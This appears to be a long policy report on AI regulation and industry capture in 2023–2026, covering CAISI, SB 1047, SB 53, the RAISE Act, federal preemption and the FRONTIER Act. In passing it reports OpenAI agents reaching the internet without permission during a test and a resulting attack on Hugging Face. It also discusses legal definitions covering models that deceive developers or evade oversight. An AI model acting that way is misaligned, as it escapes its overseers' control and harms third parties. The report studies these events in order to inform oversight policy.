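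The British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, by Transformer's count. Developers also seem to use more of its work. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit it with finding several weaknesses and credit none to CAISI. However, CAISI may have reported findings privately, and companies decide what to mention. Transformer is not a neutral observer of the funding debate, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

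Like CAISI, the British institute has no power to regulate companies. It also has close ties to politicians, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But it continued to publish, and in December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced a public assessment based on two years of testing. Such ties therefore don't necessarily stop a testing body from publishing. CAISI's weaker position probably has more to do with its small budget, frequent changes of leadership and the decision to stop its public reports.

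### Comparison with the car safety regulator

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration shows how legal powers strengthen oversight. Congress gave it a little over $200 million for vehicle safety in 2024, not counting its road safety grants to the states. It crashes cars into walls, measures the effects on dummies, and publishes the results.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | US car safety regulator |
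|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | About $88 million | Just over $200 million for vehicle safety |
| Can it demand information? | No | No | Yes, including crash reports and company documents |
| Can it stop a dangerous product? | No | No | It can order a recall |
| Does it publish its findings? | Mostly not since June 2026 | Yes | Yes |

Carmakers certify that their own new models meet the regulator's standards. The regulator does not approve the models before sale but investigates afterwards. An AI regulator could work the same way without holding up every release.

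The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has already used its power to demand information about AI in cars. In October 2023 a driverless taxi made by Cruise, a General Motors company, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging. Because the company was legally required to report such crashes fully, the regulator could penalise the omission, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. OpenAI had no equivalent federal duty to report when it noticed its agents reaching the internet in May 2026.

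Congress did not give the federal government power to regulate car safety until 1966, when about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. AI accidents have caused far less harm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may therefore lack power because Congress tends to regulate after many people have died, rather than because AI companies have unusual influence.

Money and powers do not guarantee independence either. The Federal Aviation Administration is far larger than the car regulator and can ground aircraft, but it let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. A stronger CAISI would also need rules to stop it from relying too much on the companies it tests.

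### Why federal capacity is weak

Most of the scientists and engineers in CAISI's budget request would earn $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to come for temporary "tours of duty". Doubling the pay of all 34 proposed employees would cost another $4.9 million a year, a small sum by industry standards, but federal pay rules would not allow it.

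Hiring rules also make recruitment harder. One of CAISI's advertisements for a research scientist required American citizenship, which excludes many people working in AI. NIST also told applicants that reviewers would read only the first two pages of a résumé. These rules cause difficulty across the government, so AI companies are not responsible for them, but the companies benefit when they can outbid the government for its best staff.

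Congress kept CAISI's budget at $10 million for three years while the industry grew rapidly, and gave the centre neither a permanent legal basis nor the power to demand information. Both parties now support a larger budget, so deliberate hostility is an unlikely explanation. Spending ceilings and disagreement over which committee should control AI seem to have slowed the work. The House bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit but withdrew that amendment too.

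Conflict inside the administration best explains the events of 2026. Officials removed a director with ties to a company they were fighting, and others stopped the public reports while they argued over who should control testing. The damage was more serious than one would guess from the budget, because the centre has no legal powers and depends on companies and other agencies taking it seriously.

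Sacks, who was still advising the White House, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models. His view may have helped keep testing voluntary. But the instruction to stop publishing came from officials who wanted more attention to security and were willing to accept more interference with companies' plans. Although less information reached the public, that alone does not make the halt a victory for the industry.

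### Companies that wanted a stronger CAISI

In June 2026, OpenAI publicly asked for CAISI to receive more resources and responsibilities. It also privately discussed with officials how to preserve the centre's power. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's technical ability and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI's support for the centre does not fit the theory that AI companies always try to keep regulators underfunded and uninformed.

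OpenAI may sincerely have wanted competent government testing, but it also had commercial reasons to want it. If CAISI lost influence, security agencies would probably take over more of the testing, and analysts cited in the Hindustan Times thought those agencies might delay releases. CAISI is a familiar civilian body that works by agreement, which makes it easier for a company to deal with. A government test can also reassure customers, even if the government has no power to act on a bad result.

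More money for voluntary testing would increase CAISI's budget and staff, and perhaps its access to models, without giving officials legal power over developers. This resembles the mild regulation that Peltzman's theory predicts. Whether companies support such funding is less revealing than whether they would support a CAISI that could demand their internal records or stop a training run.

CAISI's loss of its public role in 2026 is a weak example of capture under the three-part test. The shift away from openness was clear, but as far as is known, it was caused by officials pursuing their own aims, and at least one leading developer lobbied for the opposite. The case for industry influence is stronger for the powers that CAISI never had, because the companies that support the centre have mostly supported voluntary testing. Judging whether companies stopped Congress from granting those powers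 requires looking at what happened to the bills that would have created binding duties.

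## What happened to the main attempts to bind AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026 a president, several states and a few members of Congress tried to impose binding duties on the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 California had a frontier safety law in force and New York's was about to take effect, but Congress had passed nothing comparable. AI companies and their investors opposed many of these measures, and several became weaker before they passed. There is fairly good evidence that companies helped weaken the laws in California and New York. The evidence is thinner for the other measures, either because politicians had their own reasons for opposing them or because the companies lost.

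### The reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order

Executive Order 14110 created the first federal reporting duty that applied to AI training itself. Companies above the compute threshold had to report how they protected their model weights and the results of their safety tests. They did not have to pass those tests, and the order gave officials no power to delay a model. Commerce began requiring reports in early 2024.

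NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, attacked the order as red tape. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the investors who later funded Leading the Future, endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024 and gave AI policy as one of their reasons. But Trump had already promised to cancel the order at a rally in December 2023. He revoked it on his first day back in office, along with 77 other Biden orders and memoranda on subjects from immigration to climate.

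The revocation moved policy in a direction that part of the industry wanted, but a new president's wish to undo his predecessor's work is enough to explain it without lobbying. It is also hard to say what the public lost, because the reporting duty lasted little more than a year and Commerce did not publish the companies' reports. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials learned anything useful from them.

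### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was much more demanding. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a March draft that would have imposed safety duties on developers and created a new state body to oversee them. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). That analysis opens with a warning by current and former employees of frontier companies about the risks of AI.

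The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, along with expensive modifications of such models. Before training began, the developer would have had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled;
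- write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and follow it.

Before using the model for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally. SB 1047 would therefore have directly regulated private AI research at stages that most American law does not cover.

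Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken American technological leadership. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) lists OpenAI among the opponents. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

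Anthropic instead offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), the company proposed in a letter of 23 July that the state hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused and do less to police their precautions beforehand. Anthropic also wanted to remove requirements it considered burdensome or counterproductive.

Legislators accepted much of this in August. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), they narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred and dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, the state office that would have issued detailed guidance. Some of the Division's functions passed to the Government Operations Agency, which could set binding rules for auditors. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* notes that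 the bill now included a Board of Frontier Models instead. One of its nine members would have come from the AI industry, and all nine would have had to be free of outside influence.

After these changes, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, but remained concerned about the audits and the agency's powers. Both chambers passed the bill at the end of August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

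### SB 1047 and SB 53 clause by clause

Exactly a year later Newsom signed a second Wiener bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm memo, calls SB 1047 "a stricter version" of SB 53. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, provides the text of the new law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), so the two can be compared directly.

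| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training; must be detailed enough for an outsider to check | Required and published; the company chooses most of the content |
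| Dangerous models | No release or internal use if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the company publishes a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a model |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty; the plan must describe how the company uses outside assessors |
| Accident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
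| Internal use | Same safety assessment as for release | Summary of risk assessments to the state, usually every three months |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protects all employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risks | Protects employees whose job is to deal with the risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
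| Updating the law | A state agency can change the compute threshold | A state department can only recommend changes to the legislature |

For a large model, SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines than SB 53 does. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on computing to train a model, then breaks the law in a way that damages someone's property. Under SB 1047, a court could have fined it 10% of that amount, or $100 million, and up to $300 million for a later violation, and could also have awarded damages. Under SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.1% of the computing cost in this example. SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the state can fine a company for a missing report or a broken promise in its safety plan even if nobody is harmed.

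The definition of a reportable accident matters just as much. SB 1047 would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. When OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in May 2026, there would have been a good case that SB 1047 required a report within 72 hours, assuming the models were large enough to be covered. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that SB 53 did not require a report. California's lawsuit over the attack relies on older laws instead.

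SB 53 still constrains large developers. They must follow the safety plans they publish, and if they materially change a plan, they must publish their reasons within 30 days. The plans must cover the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model evades oversight. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, industry influence on SB 53 would be weak capture at most, because the public is probably better off with this law than with none.

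### Who wanted the changes

The August 2024 amendments are the best evidence of company influence. Anthropic requested changes in writing in July, and legislators granted the most important ones within a month. Anthropic then complained about two remaining features, the audits and the agency's power over auditors, and SB 53 contains neither. An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits, but legislators removed the requirement in September 2025, shortly before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that month, while trade groups including the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed it.

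But SB 53 only partly matches what Anthropic wanted. In 2024 the company wanted the threat of liability to replace advance supervision. SB 53 has little of either, since it dropped the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm and left only small fines. On this point the law is closer to what OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted, though they had asked for no state law on the subject.

Others objected to SB 1047 too. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the speaker of the state Assembly that there were "still substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The Chamber of Commerce cited letters and statements from two California Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna. Lofgren later supported a much larger budget for federal AI testing, so she did not oppose oversight in general. Some academics feared that the bill would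 discourage developers from publishing their models openly.

In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom said he vetoed the bill because a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller ones might be equally dangerous. This was a fair criticism. The state agency could have changed the bill's compute threshold but not its $100 million cost requirement, so cheaper models would have been exempt whatever their capabilities. But SB 53, which Newsom signed, has the same weakness. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test. Perhaps he thought a narrow law was tolerable if it mainly required disclosure, but his stated reason does not explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other.

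After the veto, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53's preamble cites their report as the source of sound principles. Their report helps explain why the new bill concentrated on disclosure. It explains less well why the bill left out the audits, since the experts also saw value in independent assessment.

Newsom also had an economic reason for caution. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a statement by three of the bill's backers, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, notes that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list were in California. A governor may protect an industry of that size without being lobbied. Encode and Economic Security California Action later sponsored SB 53, according to California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). The Senate gave it final approval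 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Wiener and his allies needed a bill that Newsom would sign, so they had reason to drop whatever he might dislike, even if no company had asked them to.

The California case meets two parts of the test reasonably well. The texts show a shift towards what the companies wanted, and the companies' letters show that they intended it. The companies probably caused the August amendments. Their influence on the veto is plausible but unproven, because no public record shows what persuaded Newsom. Whether the public interest suffered is also open to dispute. People who think annual audits and a shutdown capability would have prevented accidents like those of 2026 at a modest cost will see a loss to the public, while those who agree with Lofgren will see the correction of a flawed bill.

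### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its most important clause, which resembled one in SB 1047, prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Andreessen Horowitz and technology trade groups opposed it.

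In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill on the understanding that legislators would later pass changes she had negotiated. The revised version largely follows SB 53. It dropped the ban on risky releases, limited the main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But it kept the 72-hour deadline and added a supervisory office inside the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

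Companies and trade groups had six months after the vote to lobby Hochul before she signed the bill, and during that time Leading the Future announced its campaign against the bill's co-author, Alex Bores. Hochul removed the clause that industry had most reason to dislike. However, she said she wanted New York and California to share a standard, which a governor could sincerely prefer to two different sets of rules. The week before she signed, President Trump had also issued an order threatening states whose AI laws he considered onerous. The case that industry influenced her changes is therefore moderate, about as strong as the one in California.

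The two cases are linked because New York copied California. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom had presented his law as a blueprint for other states. If companies did weaken the California law, they also got a weaker law in New York without having to win the whole argument again.

### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado regulated the use of AI more than research on it. Its 2024 AI Act dealt with systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and they had to tell customers about their systems' risks. Businesses that used the systems had to assess their effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with public reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

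Colorado's AI Act never took effect in its original form. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, as saying that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

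The new law is clearly weaker, and xAI plainly wanted the old one gone. But Polis had doubts about the Act from the day he signed it, and many employers outside the AI industry disliked it too. The threat of losing in court to the federal government may have mattered more than anything an AI company did. Showing that the companies were decisive would require evidence from inside the negotiations.

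### Utah's HB 286

The White House intervened more directly in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286 in 2026 to regulate developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, as they do in California. Those with popular chatbots that minors might use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

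A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) says that Fiefia withdrew it. The two accounts are compatible if he no longer had the votes. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill as a senator in 2027.

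The order of events makes it quite likely that the White House letter killed the bill. But this was capture only if the industry caused the shift, and there is no public evidence that a company asked for the letter. David Sacks, who opposed state regulation, was still the White House's AI adviser at the time. Yet the administration had announced two months earlier that it would fight state AI laws, which is enough to explain a letter against HB 286. If an email emerged in which a developer requested the letter, Utah would become one of the strongest cases of capture.

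### Illinois's SB 315

In May 2026, Illinois legislators went further than California by passing SB 315, which requires independent audits of the largest developers. California had removed that requirement from SB 53 the year before. By September, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's office was listing SB 315 among the state frontier safety laws that her federal bill would replace.

The audit requirement in SB 315 is evidence that AI companies cannot remove every clause they dislike. The timing may also have helped. A legislator in 2026 could copy most of the text from California, and the companies were already used to publishing safety plans, so an audit of those plans was a smaller step than it had been in 2024. Whether the audits change anything will depend on who pays the auditors and what the auditors check. Fiefia told a panel in December that Utah was also considering the problem that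 a company that chooses its own auditor may choose a lenient one.

### The moratorium and the president's order

While states were writing these laws, parts of the industry were trying to get Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that would have banned enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace them. Large technology companies lobbied for the ban, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected to it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried that it would stop states from protecting children and musicians.

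This vote is the best single piece of evidence against the view that the AI industry controls Congress. The companies had said in advance that they wanted this specific ban, and the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. But it was an extreme ban, and many senators who rejected it would have accepted a narrower one.

The administration then tried to achieve a similar result without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order displaces no state law by itself, but it makes such laws expensive to pass and defend, and Colorado's experience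 suggests that this can be enough.

On 20 March 2026 the White House followed with a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Congress did not enact the framework. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) praised its emphasis on American leadership. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

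These steps gave the industry much of what it had failed to win in the Senate, and Sacks had a formal role in carrying out the order while he still held investments in AI companies. This was more than a coincidence of interests, but it is still uncertain what led Trump to sign the order. He had opposed AI regulation since promising in 2023 to cancel Biden's order, and he presented the issue as a race with China, so he might have signed the same order with a different adviser.

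### The FTC's proposed policy statement

Executive Order 14365 also called on the FTC to explain when its power over deceptive practices overrides state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement, under which a law like Colorado's original Act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

Courts can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, but it is difficult to identify a federal scheme that state AI laws would conflict with. Congress has passed no general law on AI models, and the FTC's power over deception does not cover audits or incident reports. If a state requires a developer to test a hiring model for discrimination, the developer can run the test and still make only truthful statements to consumers, so the two duties do not conflict. A conflict is more plausible if the state makes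 the developer change a model's accurate answers, because the FTC could argue that the altered answers mislead people.

A policy statement does not bind courts, and since *Loper Bright* judges do not have to defer to the agency's reading of the law. EPIC made the same basic objection in its comments of 31 July. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026.

The nearest precedent is the banking agencies' preemption of state mortgage laws, but those agencies had much more specific powers than the FTC, and the FTC was responding to a request from the president. Proving capture would require showing that companies shaped the request or the FTC's response, and nobody has shown that so far.

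### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious bill in Congress began as a proposal to override some state law in exchange for new federal duties on developers. On 4 June 2026 the California Republican Jay Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. For three years, states could not have regulated how companies build models, though they could still have regulated how people use them.

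The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complains that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Examiner also says the draft would not have overridden laws such as Illinois's SB 315. But Trahan's office, the better authority on her own bill, said federal rules would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

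The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills. The one with the safety duties, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties, all for developers of models above 10^26 operations:

| Developer | Additional test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department |
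| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Give a licensed outside body access to internal records for continuous assessment |

The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that failed to file a report for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. If the commerce secretary found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the government could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the company could challenge either in court.

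The bill would give officials this power over private AI research, which no American law gives them today. In exchange, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate the people who use AI and apply their general laws.

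The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that promotes independent audits, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement that Capitol Releases published. But the institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Commerce would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans and the rules for the outside assessors. If state laws lapsed when the president signed the bill, developers could spend at least six months with neither set of rules fully in place. Agencies also miss deadlines. BIS, for example, never finished its reporting rule under Biden's order.

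As introduced, the Act is poor evidence of capture. It would give companies the single national standard they want, but with heavier fines and stronger government powers than any state has adopted. The CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support. A sceptic could reasonably fear future capture, because federal duties may be easier to weaken once the state laws have gone. For example, Congress could refuse to fund the new Commerce office, or a president friendly to the industry could appoint someone who never issues an order.

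### The rewrite of November 2026

On 19 November, after the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released a new summary of the Act. The Act would now use floor preemption, which leaves more protective state laws in place. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

It may be hard to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law requires a report within 15 days of any loss of control over a model, while a state requires one within 72 hours but only if someone is injured. The state's deadline is shorter, but the federal law covers more incidents. A company might have to follow both laws, or ask a court to choose between them.

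Obernolte had not accepted the changes by 1 December, and Trahan had published no full text. In September, Obernolte had said he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December. If a bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Ted Lieu of California, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject any bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

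Lieu introduced his own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written might not have applied to the event that prompted it. The simpler explanation for this drafting error is that the two legislators wrote the bill in a hurry, with little technical help, although such an error could easily be mistaken for industry influence.

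### One set of rules or fifty

The industry's case for overriding state law is strongest for companies that sell ordinary AI products across the country. Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, told the December panel that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to verify them. States may also define AI differently, so one product could fall under three incompatible sets of rules. Large companies can hire lawyers for each state, but a small one might have to stop serving some states.

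The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. His figure therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption, which is disputed. No independent estimate supports his figure.

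States reply that they are acting because Congress has not. In a letter of 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze in the June draft and warned that "the tech industry will almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against other state laws. Fiefia, who signed the letter, told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI." He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but wants states to handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Butler suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them, which would give companies one standard without weakening those protections.

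The complaint that developers would face fifty sets of rules is weak in the case of frontier safety. Only a few states have passed such laws, and the California and New York laws and the failed Utah bill use nearly the same thresholds and the same basic duties. A developer that writes one good safety plan could probably satisfy all of them with small changes, and the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The remaining differences are manageable. For example, a company can meet both New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day deadline by reporting within 72 hours.

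Companies have also lost at the state level. In Connecticut, the CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor, Ned Lamont, for a veto in May, but he signed the bill. Opponents of state laws have to win in every state unless a federal statute settles the matter nationwide. That is why the industry cares so much about preemption, and why its failure to secure it by December 2026 matters. None of the three panellists was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law in the following year.

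### The cases compared

| Measure | Main duty or effect | Main opponents | Position in December 2026 | Evidence for capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers report large training runs and test results | Trump; some trade groups and investors | Revoked January 2025 | Weak: Trump promised this early and revoked many other orders |
| SB 1047, California | Audits, shutdown capability, no unreasonably dangerous models | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, Chamber of Commerce, some Democrats in Congress | Vetoed September 2024 | Strong for influence on the amendments; moderate for the veto |
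| SB 53, California | Published safety plans and incident reports | Trade groups | In force since January 2026 | Moderate: audits disappeared late, but the governor's views also mattered |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours | Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups | Takes effect January 2027 in a weaker form | Moderate |
| AI Act, Colorado | Care against discrimination by AI systems | xAI, Justice Department, many employers | Replaced May 2026 by a lighter law | Weak to moderate |
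| HB 286, Utah | Safety plans, child protection, incident reports | White House | Failed; sponsor plans to reintroduce it | Weak: no known request from a company |
| SB 315, Illinois | Independent audits of the largest developers | No decisive opposition | Passed May 2026 | Counts against capture |
| Ten-year moratorium | Blocks most state AI laws | Governors, attorneys general, almost every senator | Removed July 2025, 99 to 1 | Counts against capture |
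| Executive Order 14365 and March 2026 framework | Lawsuits and funding threats against states; request for a national standard | States, EPIC | Order in force; framework not enacted | Moderate: Sacks's role is suspicious, but Trump already agreed |
| FTC policy statement | Claims that federal law displaces some state AI laws | EPIC | Still a proposal | Unproven |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal audits and emergency orders in place of state frontier laws | Supporters of stricter state laws | In committee; rewrite unfinished | Weak: the federal duties exceed those of the states |

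## The charge that regulation itself would serve the largest companies

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's audit law, even though it looks like a defeat for the AI industry, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a related bill. Some critics, following Stigler's theory, think such support is the opposite type of capture, in which the largest developers want regulation because it will keep rivals out.

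### How a safety rule can keep out competitors

Some costs of regulation are about the same for every company. If an audit and its paperwork cost $20 million a year, they equal 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The smaller company might close or sell itself to a larger one, and other companies might never start.

The large company also pays the $20 million, so it gains only if it wins enough of its rivals' business. Suppose the rule forces ten companies with $50 million in revenue each to close, and the large company takes a fifth of their sales, or $100 million. At a profit margin of 30%, it earns an extra $30 million, for a net gain of $10 million. If it takes only a tenth of the sales, it earns an extra $15 million, for a net loss of $5 million.

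The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018, provides some evidence of this effect. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside suppliers of advertising and similar tools more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. The comparison with AI is loose, because in the European case customers dropped the small suppliers.

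### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Parts of the United States banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the legal shops were closed. Without the two groups ever having to meet, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

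In AI, the Baptists would be the campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be Anthropic and OpenAI. But whether a ban on Sunday alcohol sales reduces drunkenness does not depend on who profits from it. The bootleggers' support justifies examining the law closely, but it is a poor reason to reject it.

The details of a law can show whether it favours particular companies. In 1977 Congress tightened the rules for new coal-fired power stations, in effect requiring them to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned naturally cleaner coal from western states. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that this protected eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, and that there were cheaper ways to clean the air. An equivalent AI rule would add little safety but be much harder for the largest companies' rivals to meet.

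### The evidence that critics cite

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI development above a certain level of capability. The proposed agency could revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. OpenAI already had the best-known chatbot, so critics suspected that it wanted to make newcomers ask for permission.

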